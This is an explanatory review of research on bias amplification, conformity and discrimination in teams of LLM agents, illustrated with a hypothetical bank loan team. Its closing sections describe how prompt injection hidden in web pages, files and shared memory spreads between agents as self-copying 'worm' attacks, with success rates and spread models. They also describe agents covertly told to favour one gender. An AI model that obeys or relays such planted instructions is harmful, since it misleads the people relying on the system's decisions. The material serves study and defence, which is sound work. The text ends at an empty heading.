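Okawa tested the theory on two realistic tasks, using seven-round debates. In each round after the first, the agents read one another's answers and revised their own. The main variable was temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token.

In the investment task, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, each proposed how to invest $10,000 in five assets. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money that went to the United States. At temperatures below about 0.5, the agents agreed on portfolios concentrated in US assets within one or two rounds. This happened much less at higher temperatures. The low-temperature portfolios also earned lower returns, but Okawa measured returns over only five weeks, which is too short to judge the quality of the advice well.

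In the judging task, six agents compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to 148 questions. All six ran on GPT-3.5 in some debates and on GPT-4 in others. At low temperatures, the group settled more firmly on answers from its own model and agreed less often with human ratings. The debate thus strengthened the self-preference that single judges can have.

Conformity may not be the only cause. At low temperatures, identical agents give nearly identical answers from the start, so part of the agreement requires no influence. Agents were also instructed to revise their answers "based on others' opinions", which comes close to asking them to conform. This wording may explain an inconsistency in Okawa's results. The GPT agents converged in the investment task, but they appeared to behave differently in a separate task, where agents assigned jobs to "Jane" or "John" and were told only to update their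 answer. When Okawa fitted the formula to those debates, the estimated conformity of the GPT models was negative, which implies moving away from the majority, while Llama and DeepSeek models moved towards it.

In a simple choice between two options, groups of different models reached a weaker consensus than groups of identical ones. Okawa gave the agents an artificial lean of varying strength towards one option. Across that range, groups of three identical agents ended with m between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. In the formula, each model has its own tanh curve, and the average of several different curves is less steep than the steepest of them, so an imbalance grows more slowly. Opposite leans in different models also partly cancel out.

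Okawa mixed temperatures rather than models in the investment and judging tasks, with six investment agents set between 1.4 and 1.6 and ten judges between 1.3 and 1.7. The mixed groups showed less bias and performed better than groups with a single temperature. This supports the idea that variety weakens a biased consensus, but a bank that wants to combine models from different companies has evidence only from the simple choice task.

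### Is temperature a good measure of noise?

A model gives every possible next token a score, and temperature determines how strongly differences between scores affect the model's choice. If one token scores 1 point higher than the only alternative, the model picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. Okawa therefore sets β equal to 1 divided by the temperature, so lowering the temperature strengthens the effect of both conformity and the agents' own lean.

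Other experiments give less support to this equation. De Marzo and colleagues found no substantial difference in how strongly agents followed the majority at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Flint and colleagues also report that their naming-game results hold across temperatures. One possible reason is that temperature matters only when the scores are close. If following the majority scores 10 points higher than the alternative, the model will do so more than 99.8% of the time even at a temperature of 1.5. The effect in the investment task may therefore depend on how evenly matched the possible portfolios were.

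In deployed systems, agents also differ because they have different instructions, documents and search results. These differences are not random noise, and they remain even at a temperature of zero. An agent that has found an unsettled court case against the bakery has a lasting reason to disagree. The formula would represent this as a different lean h, not a lower β. Temperature is therefore a more useful stand-in for noise when identical agents read the same file than when the members of the loan team each read different ones.

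Raising the temperature would be an awkward remedy for a bank anyway, because two applicants with the same accounts could get different ratings, and each agent would still lean the same way as before. Having the agents record their ratings before reading anyone else's would avoid the first problem, though Okawa's experiments do not test this.

### Agents that never change their answer

Once a group has settled on a preference, a few stubborn members can sometimes replace it. In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only Q or only M. They then added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. In a real system, such agents might be faulty, badly configured or under an attacker's control. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that converted the rest of the group.

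| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25%. With three of the four models, M was harder to replace than Q, as expected, since groups usually chose M on their own. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without committed agents. This is further evidence that the agents weren't merely following textbook advice, which would have been to keep the letter that was working.

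The figures are rough because the researchers ran each test ten times, and only three times for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory and were tested in a larger group. The figures can't serve as safety margins for other systems, but they show that the same share of stubborn agents may change the group's preference with one model but not with another.

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, tested whether stubborn agents have influence without such a reward. Fifty agents running on Llama 3.2 discussed a policy question for ten rounds, each reading the opinions and reasons of all the others. Opinions ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Up to ten agents stayed at +2 throughout. The others began at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by one step per round. This is how far the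 others moved on average:

| Topic | No fixed agents | 2 fixed agents | 10 fixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI safety | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration rules | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.92 |

When a fifth of the agents were fixed at the extreme, nearly all the others ended up close to it. Two fixed agents had a smaller effect, and on climate change the others moved less than they had with no fixed agents. On three of the topics, agents drifted towards agreement even without fixed agents. This drift could be an inherited bias or a product of the discussion, and the experiment cannot separate the two because no agent reconsidered its opinion alone. All the fixed agents also pushed in the direction of the drift, so the experiment would have needed fixed agents at −2 to show how much a minority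 can do against it.

Berjawi and colleagues report that their agents moved much further than those in a standard mathematical model of opinion, where agents shifted by only 0.47 when ten others were fixed. That comparison depends on their choice to give each agent's original opinion half the weight in the model. With a smaller weight, the model's agents would have moved further.

As the number of fixed agents grew, the reasons the other agents gave also became more similar in meaning to those of the fixed agents, even where opinions had moved only moderately. Some of this convergence may have come from the fixed agents, which kept their opinions but rewrote their reasons every round. A bank that checks only its agents' written explanations could overestimate how much they agree.

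## Whether working together increases discrimination

Suppose the risk agent rates the bakery "medium risk" partly because of its neighbourhood. The decision agent might look for figures that support the rating, find none and disregard it. Or it might have the same bias, treat the rating as independent confirmation, and refuse the loan with more confidence than either agent would have had alone.

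Some people expect discussion to correct prejudice because agents have to give each other reasons, and a prejudice is hard to justify from a set of financial accounts. In a mixed team, opposite prejudices may also partly cancel out. Others argue that agents share many stereotypes, so each finds its own in the others' messages and conformity reinforces them. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, argue for this pessimistic view and call the optimistic one unverified. The naming-game experiments cannot settle the matter, because nothing in that game showed that one letter was a worse choice, whereas a loan file contains evidence that could contradict a prejudice.

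### Measuring discrimination by a whole team

Imagine that the loan team decides on 100 applications from women and 100 from men, and that 60 applicants in each group would repay. The team approves 45 of those 60 women and 54 of those 60 men. It also approves 10 of the 40 applicants in each group who would not repay. Measures of fairness compare a rate between the two groups, and the result depends on the rate:

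| Measure | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved (demographic parity) | 55% | 64% | 9 points |
| Share of good borrowers approved (equal opportunity) | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| Share of bad borrowers approved (false positive rate) | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| Share of approved applicants who repay (precision) | 81.8% | 84.4% | 2.6 points |
| Share of decisions that are correct (accuracy) | 75% | 84% | 9 points |

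Another measure, equalised odds, adds the gap for good borrowers to the gap for bad ones, and comes to 15 points here. The same decisions look nearly fair by precision and clearly unfair by equal opportunity. If the groups repay at different rates, a system that makes mistakes can rarely close every gap at once, so the bank has to decide which gaps matter most. Approval rates are the easiest to measure. To measure precision, the bank has to wait years to see who repays, and the other measures depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank never finds out. Researchers therefore use old records that include the outcome.

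To show that working together caused a gap in the team's decisions, researchers have to compare the team with its members working alone.

### Small typical changes and a few large ones

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 20 teams. Each team had three different models, chosen from ten made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Twelve teams judged from short personal profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, and eight judged the credit risk of a German bank's customers. The profiles included the person's gender. The agents discussed each case for up to five rounds and stopped when they all agreed, which they nearly always did. In one format they talked openly from the start, and in the other each agent wrote an independent draft before reading the others' answers.

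The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women for three of the income teams.

| Team | Each member alone | Open discussion | Drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

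The team with Mistral Nemo had a larger gap than any of its members, and the team with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller one. Testing the members separately would not have revealed either result.

For every team, the researchers calculated the percentage change in the gap from each member alone to the team. The accuracy gap shrank by a median of 2.9% on income and 8.3% on credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons it grew by at least 38% on income and 45% on credit, and in the worst 1% it more than doubled. Precision was an exception to the pattern of small reductions, with its gap growing by a median of 6% on income and 10% on credit. In the worst 1% of income comparisons, the precision gap reached about ten times its original size.

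That last figure is large partly because it comes from dividing by a very small number. Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of 0.023, while its team with GPT-4.1 and Claude had one of 0.256 in open discussion, about eleven times as large. But Claude alone had a gap of 0.277, slightly larger than the team's. Although a bank that replaced Grok 4 with this team would have made its precision gap much larger, the discussion need not have created a prejudice that no member had.

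The smaller changes could be chance. The income test covered 488 people. If about a third were women, as in the full dataset, changing four decisions about women would move the accuracy gap by about 0.025. The Mistral team exceeded its worst member by at most 0.021. Madigan and colleagues also told single agents to answer without reasoning but told team members to give reasons, so some of the change may come from reasoning rather than from interaction with other agents. Their practical conclusion still holds, because whatever the cause, the team's score could not be inferred from its members' scores.

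### Agents that cooperate, debate or compete

The agents in those teams had no reason to take sides. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, varied how agents were supposed to treat one another. Four agents on the same model answered multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype, such as which colleague got very drunk after the office went out for drinks. The text never gave enough information to tell who it was, so "unknown" was always the right answer and the other two options were stereotypes. In some teams, each agent had to represent a social group whose interests conflicted with another's, while in others the agents did not represent any group.

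The researchers told cooperating agents to combine their reasoning, debating agents to criticise each other's arguments, and competing agents to advocate their own group's answer. They measured robustness, the share of conversations in which no agent chose a stereotype at the end. These are the results on BBQ, one of three sets of questions:

| Model and roles | One agent | Cooperating | Debating | Competing |
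|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, conflicting groups | 86.4% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no groups | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, conflicting groups | 49.9% | 40.6% | 43.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no groups | 66.0% | 59.6% | 64.1% | 53.2% |

The lower scores of groups, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as evidence that communication amplifies bias, could also arise without communication, because a group of four has four chances to fail. Suppose each agent avoids stereotypes 86.4% of the time and the agents don't influence each other. The share of cases in which all four avoid stereotypes could then range from 45.6% (1 − 4 × 0.136), if their errors never coincide, to 86.4%, if their errors always coincide. If their errors are independent, it is 0.864⁴, or 55.7%.

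The cooperating and debating groups' scores fall within this range, so they are not evidence that discussion increased discrimination. The competing group's score of 26.7% is well below the range. Llama's scores, even under competition, could have arisen without the agents influencing each other, since four independent agents would score about 6%. These comparisons assume that the single-agent column counts one answer per question. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain how they scored that column. If its scores came from four agents that could not communicate, it would be fair to compare them directly with the group scores.

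Even the fall to 26.7% may not result from the agents exchanging messages. An agent told to advocate its group's answer could choose stereotypes more often without reading any messages, and the experiment did not test such an agent alone. A bank would also have no reason to give its loan team such roles.

Another measurement better supports the pessimistic view. Nguyen and colleagues also divided the number of agents giving stereotyped answers in each round by the number that did so before reading anything. With a small GPT model, this ratio more than doubled in cooperating and debating groups. Together with the high robustness scores, this suggests that a stereotype appeared in few conversations but spread within them. Such spread can change the result of a vote, because a single biased agent in a group of four would be outvoted, but three would form a majority. Most of the spread happened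 in the first round of exchange. However, agents might also have shifted toward stereotyped answers if they had reconsidered alone, which the researchers did not test.

Groups of five cooperating Llama 3.1 70B agents scored 70.7% when every agent could read every other and 83.9% when the agents formed a chain. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o Mini, which scored 81.8% and 86.9% respectively.

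### Prejudice or decisiveness in a chain

The loan team is closer to a chain than to a debate. Li and colleagues built chains of four agents and gave them 70 scenarios, such as allocating a kidney or granting a work visa. Each scenario had three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Every agent read the reasoning of the agents before it, divided a probability of 1 among the candidates and explained its choice. The researchers measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

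G = Σ (2l − k − 1) p₍ₗ₎ / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of candidates and p₍ₗ₎ is the l-th smallest probability. The score is 0 if the agent gives every candidate the same probability and 1 if it gives one candidate all of it. With three candidates, the formula reduces to the largest probability minus the smallest, so an answer of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.4. The paper's worked example gives 0.267 for this answer because it uses a version of the coefficient that is smaller by a factor of 1.5. This difference makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but it does not affect comparisons between agents scored in the same way.

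The average score rose between the first agent and the fourth with every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the eight tested, where it fell from 0.149 to 0.119. With GPT-4o Mini, it rose from 0.099 to 0.163. With most models, the score still rose when the agents were cast as a doctor, an engineer, a lawyer and a merchant. A "reflector" that evaluated the earlier reasoning lowered the score in some chains, but the summariser that followed usually raised it again. With DeepSeek-V3, the score fell from 0.147 to 0.091 at the reflector and returned to 0.148 at the summariser.

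A rising Gini coefficient shows that agents became more decisive, but not necessarily more prejudiced. The coefficient does not depend on which candidate gains, so a chain of agents that became more confident in a young candidate in one scenario and an old one in the next would score as more biased without favouring any age group. It also does not account for the agents' reasons. In the kidney scenario, the candidates were 50, 80 and 90 years old. The first agent gave the youngest a probability of 0.8 because that patient would probably benefit for longest, and the last agent gave 0.9. Doctors disagree about how much age should count in such decisions, but using age to estimate medical benefit is different from judging a borrower by her surname.

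The test materials also make the results harder to interpret. The researchers told agents to consider age, race and gender, so an agent that ignored them would have disobeyed its instructions. The candidates were also not always equally qualified. In one hiring scenario, only one candidate had launched a diversity initiative, and another supposedly had 100 years of experience.

Counting which groups benefit would be more informative. Li and colleagues did this for a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents and found that its final choices favoured younger people, women and Black people. But they counted only the last agent's choices, so the result does not show whether the preference grew along the chain or was there from the start. Decisiveness can still turn a slight prejudice into a refusal. If the first agent's slight bias leaves an applicant just above the bank's threshold, a more confident fourth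 agent may put the applicant below it.

Another of their tests bears on the research agent, which supplies text to every later agent. In the visa scenario, a Gemini model first gave the youngest applicant a probability of 0.4 and the two others 0.3 each. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that innovative achievements often come from young people. The first agent then gave the youngest applicant 0.6, and the next three gave 0.7. Li and colleagues call the sentence neutral, although it is plainly about age and they had told the agents to consider it. Two thirds of the shift happened before any agent had read another's answer. The example covers a single scenario, but it shows how a general remark on a web page could affect the bakery's rating and then stay in the file.

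### Planting a bias in one agent or all of them

In these experiments the agents brought whatever prejudices they had. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted one, which makes its path easier to follow. Agents predicted whether students would pass or fail a course. The researchers secretly told some of them to give women, or in other runs men, "strongly more favorable consideration" in borderline cases and never to mention it. They then compared the predictions with those of a clean run:

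favour bias strength = (fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate) + (rise in the other group's)

If a clean run predicts that 30% of women and 30% of men will fail, and a run that favours women predicts 20% and 35%, the strength is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The measure isolates the effect of the planted instruction, so it would be zero for a system that was just as unfair before the instruction as after it. It therefore cannot replace the fairness gaps.

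The simplest pipeline had a single prediction agent. The two-agent pipeline added an explanation agent, which first summarised patterns in the data. The largest pipeline also included a conventional statistical classifier and a judge agent. All the agents in a run used the same model. Results differed greatly between models. With a single prediction agent and an instruction to favour women in mathematics, the strength was 0.088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.387 for Gemini 3.

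Bias in an agent that made no decisions could also affect the outcome. When only the explanation agent had the instruction, the strength was 0.228 with Gemini 3 and 0.145 with Qwen3.6 Plus, but close to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the loan team, the document agent's summary could have a similar effect on a risk agent without that bias.

Wu and colleagues also report that biased agents have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The table compares the combined effect with that sum for instructions favouring women in mathematics, and the pattern is much less regular than their claim implies.

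| Model | Two agents: sum of separate effects | Two agents: both biased | Largest pipeline: sum of separate effects | Largest pipeline: all agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.231 | 0.132 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.704 | 0.497 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.131 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.328 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

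The joint effect exceeds the sum in four of the ten comparisons. The difference is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only for Gemini 3 in the largest pipeline. That uncertainty is considerable because the test set had just 79 students. In a second dataset, on Portuguese classes, Gemini 3's joint effect was 0.140 and the sum was 0.113.

The design of the largest pipeline probably explains Gemini's result. A biased prediction that contradicts the classifier goes to the judge, and an unbiased judge can reject it. A biased judge has few disagreements to decide if the prediction agent usually agrees with the classifier. When both are biased, the prediction agent produces more disagreements and the judge resolves them in the same direction, without either needing to persuade the other.

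### Hiding who wrote each answer

If some of the harm comes from agents deferring to one another, builders can try to remove the cues for deference. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied one such cue, the labels that tell an agent which answer is its own and which is a peer's. When two agents disagree, conformity (as they measure it) is how often an agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. They model the difference as follows:

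conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / B

Here b is how strongly the agent already believed each answer, w is the extra weight it gives to a message because of who wrote it, and B is the total weight on all answers after the update. Suppose a risk agent starts with a weight of 6 on "low", 3 on "medium" and 1 on "high". It answered "low", and a peer answered "medium". If it adds 2 for each message, "low" has 8 of the total weight of 14, and the agent will keep its answer 57% of the time. If it adds 6 for the peer's message and 1 for its own, "medium" has 9 of 17, and the agent will switch to "medium" 53% of the time, although the peer has offered no new evidence.

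Removing the labels makes the two w terms equal. Choi and colleagues tested this on five models and four sets of reasoning questions, with each agent reading one peer's answer. The labels made agents favour the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions, where agents switched to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept their own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, they switched 51.2% of the time and kept their own answer 48.8% of the time. The rate at which agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer fell by only 14.9%.

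These questions had nothing to do with social groups, so the effect on discrimination is a guess. Anonymity should help when an agent gives up a sound judgement out of deference, but it can't help when both agents share a stereotype and find each other's arguments convincing. Anonymity is also hard to apply in the loan team, because a summary of bank statements obviously comes from the document agent. The bank could hide job titles and expressions of confidence, but it should keep the source of each fact, since a claim from a tax return deserves more trust than one from a customer review.

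### Judging the evidence before reading the discussion

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, tested a remedy that combined this kind of masking with a commitment made in advance. They wrote 100 cases in which retrieved documents contained both safe and dangerous advice. Five agents discussed each case, and a sixth, the arbiter, read the documents and the discussion and then decided. The researchers kept the documents the same and varied the social setting. Under the remedy, the arbiter first made a provisional decision from the documents alone. It then read the discussion without names, titles or claims of certainty, and could change its decision only if the discussion contained evidence it had overlooked.

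The table shows how often an arbiter on a DeepSeek model adopted the dangerous advice.

| Social setting | Ordinary debate | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status, balanced evidence | 0% | 0% |
| Three of five agents argue for the dangerous advice | 100% | 2% |
| An agent with a senior title argues for it | 86% | 0% |
| Its advocates use very confident wording | 100% | 0% |

In a separate run that removed one component at a time, the full method failed in 5% of cases with a dangerous majority, compared with 16% without the early commitment and 4% without masking. Commitment therefore helped much more than masking against a majority, while masking made a slight difference to the influence of titles. When the arbiter was simply told to resist peer pressure, it produced unusable output in 81% of the majority cases.

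Early commitment suits this task unusually well because the model never adopted the dangerous advice when working alone, so its first judgement was worth protecting. If the bank's decision agent has an inherited bias against a neighbourhood, committing early will preserve that bias and make it harder for another agent to correct. The bank therefore needs to know beforehand whether the agent's first decision is less prejudiced than the discussion. The drafts-first format in the income experiment was a weaker form of commitment, since agents could abandon their drafts freely, and in two of the three teams shown above it gave a larger accuracy gap than open discussion.

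### A statistical model as a check

A conventional classifier reads only numbers and categories, so another agent's arguments cannot influence it. Wu and colleagues' largest pipeline used the classifier's probability whenever the classifier and the prediction agent agreed on pass or fail, and the judge agent decided the remaining cases. When only the prediction agent was instructed to favour women in mathematics, the average strength of the bias was 74% lower than in the two-agent pipeline, and accuracy stayed about the same. The judge may account for some of this reduction, because the researchers added it together with the classifier.

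The protection weakened when every agent was biased. Gemini 3 then reached 0.366, compared with 0.497 in the two-agent pipeline. A bank should therefore avoid giving the judge the same model and instructions as the agents it supervises, although the experiment did not test a mixed team.

A classifier can also discriminate. If the bank trains it on past loans, the data reflect loan officers' choices about who could borrow and do not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The favour bias strength cannot detect this problem, because the clean run uses the same classifier. Wu and colleagues recommend a calibrated classifier, meaning that about 20% of applicants with a predicted 20% risk of default do default. They describe no calibration step for their own classifier, and the bank would have to check calibration separately for each group of applicants.

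### Auditing the loan team

An auditor could start with pairs of applications that are identical except for the owner's name and gender, or the bakery's address. The whole team of agents should process both applications. The auditor should compare how often the team refuses applicants, asks for extra documents or sends files to a human, because it may discriminate in any of these ways. An invented owner has no history on the web for the research agent to find, so the auditor would have to supply the same stored search results for both versions, and then test separately whether real searches return worse material about some groups.

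To measure the effect of teamwork, the auditor needs each agent to decide the same files alone, with the same instructions about giving reasons. One agent should also reconsider its own answer as many times as the team exchanges messages, to separate the effect of other agents from the effect of thinking again. The comparison should use the decision the bank would act on, because a single agent will nearly always look better under a rule that fails the team whenever any member is biased.

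Small samples often miss modest gaps between groups. Suppose about half of all applicants get a loan and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. With unrelated applications, the auditor needs roughly 1,600 per group. With matched pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, about 310 pairs are enough if changing the name alters the decision in a tenth of them. The auditor should also process some files several times without changing them, to learn how often the decision changes anyway.

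If a gap appears, the auditor can trace it by swapping messages between the two versions of a file. If the risk agent's rating changes when it receives the other version's summary, the difference is in the summary. The auditor could also plant a mild preference in one agent at a time, and then in all of them, to see how well the rest of the team contains it. These tests should include preferences for women and for men, since instructions to favour women had more effect in the mathematics data and instructions to favour men had more in the Portuguese data. The bank would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changes a model, because with the same biased instructions in the two-agent pipeline, the shift in favour of women was nearly four times as large with Gemini 3 as with GPT-5.4.

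## Attacks that travel in messages between agents

An auditor may plant a preference in one agent to see how the rest of the team is affected. An attacker can try something similar from outside with prompt injection, by putting instructions where an agent will read them. That agent can then pass the instructions to agents that never read web pages or email from strangers themselves.

### Why a model may obey text it should only read

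Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. When a well-written program looks up an applicant in a database, it sends the command and the applicant's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model has no such separation. The bank's instructions, the research agent's report and a customer's review all arrive as tokens in one context. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that all these tokens influence the output, wherever they came from.

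Developers put markers around the parts of a context and train models to give the operator's instructions priority. This makes a model less likely to obey an instruction on a web page, but it is a learned behavior that the software does not enforce. Agents also can't refuse every request that arrives in a message. When the decision agent asked the research agent to look for a record of the rent settlement, the research agent was right to search again. The wording of a request alone often doesn't show whether an agent should follow it.

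Attackers exploit this by making their text look like a normal request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with a plausible story. OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

A report from another agent can be more persuasive than the page it draws on. The risk agent receives a tidy report in the usual format, from an agent whose reports it has been instructed to use, and never sees the page's hidden text or odd address. Builders often add to this trust by checking what enters the system but not the messages agents send each other inside it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a compliance agent that reads a planted instruction in a tool's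 output and wrongly approves a request. The orchestrator then passes the approval on without rechecking it.

### From a web page to a loan

If the bakery's website contains a hidden instruction to report that the business has no debts, the research agent may well ignore it or warn the bank. If the agent obeys, the risk agent rates the loan as less risky and the decision agent approves it. Only the research agent has obeyed the attacker, since the other two did their jobs correctly using false information.

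The research agent can also relay the attack without obeying it. Its report might quote the hidden sentence in an extract from the site, and the risk agent might then obey the sentence. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. Some agents did not carry out the harmful action in the attacker's instructions but still sent the instructions to other agents. A bank that looks only for agents behaving badly would miss agents that only pass the attack on.

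An agent that obeys a self-copying instruction does something harmful and also repeats the instruction in its output. Each agent that obeys becomes a new source of the instruction, as with a computer worm, so the attacker needs to reach only one agent.

An attack can also outlast the task if an agent writes it into shared memory, which researchers call memory poisoning. The loan team might keep a file of lessons from past applications, and the research agent might save a note there that businesses of a certain kind need no debt check. Agents handling other applicants would read the note weeks later, after the program had cleared the context that contained the web page. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that agents spread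 by openly persuading one another. The agents wrote the ideas into files, so the ideas survived when the researchers reset the agents' contexts.

### An early demonstration

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested self-copying instructions on teams of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained the attack, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote the answer. Lee and Tiwari compared this with an attack that told the first agent to give the next agent an instruction but did not copy itself.

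When all agents could read the full message history, the self-copying attack was usually more successful than the simpler attack at spreading scams, malware links and false content. Its success rate was 13.92% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5. For data theft, which required several agents to work together, the simpler attack did better in teams of more than three, probably because copying added a step that each agent could get wrong.

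Letting agents read only part of the history protected the team much better against ordinary injection than against the self-copying attack. Ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to copy it broke the chain.

GPT-4o recognised attacks better than GPT-3.5, but when it followed one, it copied the attack's text and carried out the harmful task more accurately, so it was not safer overall.

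### When an attack keeps spreading

Suppose each affected agent messages k others that the attack has not yet reached, and each of them obeys with probability p. The average number of agents that each affected agent adds is:

R = k × p

Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number. Step n of the attack reaches Rⁿ new agents on average. With k = 5 and p = 0.1, R is 0.5, and an attack that starts with one agent affects two in total on average, including the first. With k = 5 and p = 0.3, R is 1.5, and the tenth step reaches about 58 new agents on average if the population is large enough. An attack with R above 1 can still fail by chance. In this example it dies out about 32% of the time, most often because none of the first five agents obeys.

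In a chain, each agent messages only one other, so R cannot exceed 1. In a full network of n agents, each agent messages all the others, so k is n − 1 and R exceeds 1 when p is above 1/(n − 1). This threshold is about 33% for four agents and 2% for fifty.

For a team of four, the bank mainly needs to know whether the attack will reach the agent that makes the decision. The table assumes that the first agent has already obeyed, that each affected agent messages each of its contacts once, and that the outcomes are independent.

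| Chance that an agent obeys | Attack reaches the last agent in a chain | Attack reaches the same agent in a full network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 27% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 51% | 98% |

In the chain, three agents in a row have to obey, which has probability p³. In the full network, the attack can reach the last agent directly or through either or both of the others. The direct line between the loan team's research and decision agents would give the attack such a shortcut.

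But the outcomes are unlikely to be independent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. If all four agents run on the same model, a text that works on one will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, half of all attacks would work on every agent and half on none. An attack would then reach the end of the chain 50% of the time instead of 12.5%, so the chain would give no protection.

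Mixing models may help. Suppose each agent messages four others, half the agents run on a model that obeys 60% of the time, and the rest run on one that obeys 10% of the time. R is then 4 × 0.35 = 1.4, compared with 2.4 if every agent ran on the first model, so the attack still spreads, but more slowly.

### Projected and measured spread

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. They began by overriding one agent's instructions, which is easier than persuading it through a web page. The attack reached all ten agents in 4.7 turns on average, and all fifty in about 10.7. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of affected agents can at most double each turn, so reaching ten agents takes at least four turns and reaching fifty takes at least six.

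This rapid spread depended on agents retrieving the attack from memory. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, based partly on a model's rating of their importance. The attack included text that raised its own rating to 10 out of 10. Without that text, its average rating was 1.94 and it disappeared after about three turns.

Zhang and colleagues estimated R for OpenClaw agents running on five models. Across 2,250 trials, their attack succeeded in 40% of cases with the most resistant model and 84% with the least resistant. Assuming that each agent has five contacts, they calculated R as 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2. These values are projections because nobody measured the number of contacts. The success rates also allow up to three attempts on each agent. The attack survived each step 74% of the time when models had to restate it in their own words, and 86% to 96% of the time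 when agents passed on a link or a software package.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R in simulations of 30 personal assistants with private memories. The assistants could not message one another, but their users exchanged files, and the researchers planted the attack in three of them. Each assistant affected early on passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models, and at least 90% of those running on the two least resistant. It relied on an outside server that restored damaged copies of the instructions, so blocking connections to unknown servers would have removed that mechanism.

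Transmission varied widely around these averages. About 53% of affected assistants did not pass the attack on, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single file accounted for 22 of 30 infections over 41 time steps. Clearing one assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could read the file again. Screening the most widely shared files first would probably prevent more infections than screening files at random.

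Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, report an attack that did not spread. One agent in a group chat revealed a secret, and the two others did not repeat it. But the researchers ran each test only three to five times on a small Llama 3 model, and not repeating a secret is different from resisting an instruction to copy text.

### Fourteen attack types against six agents

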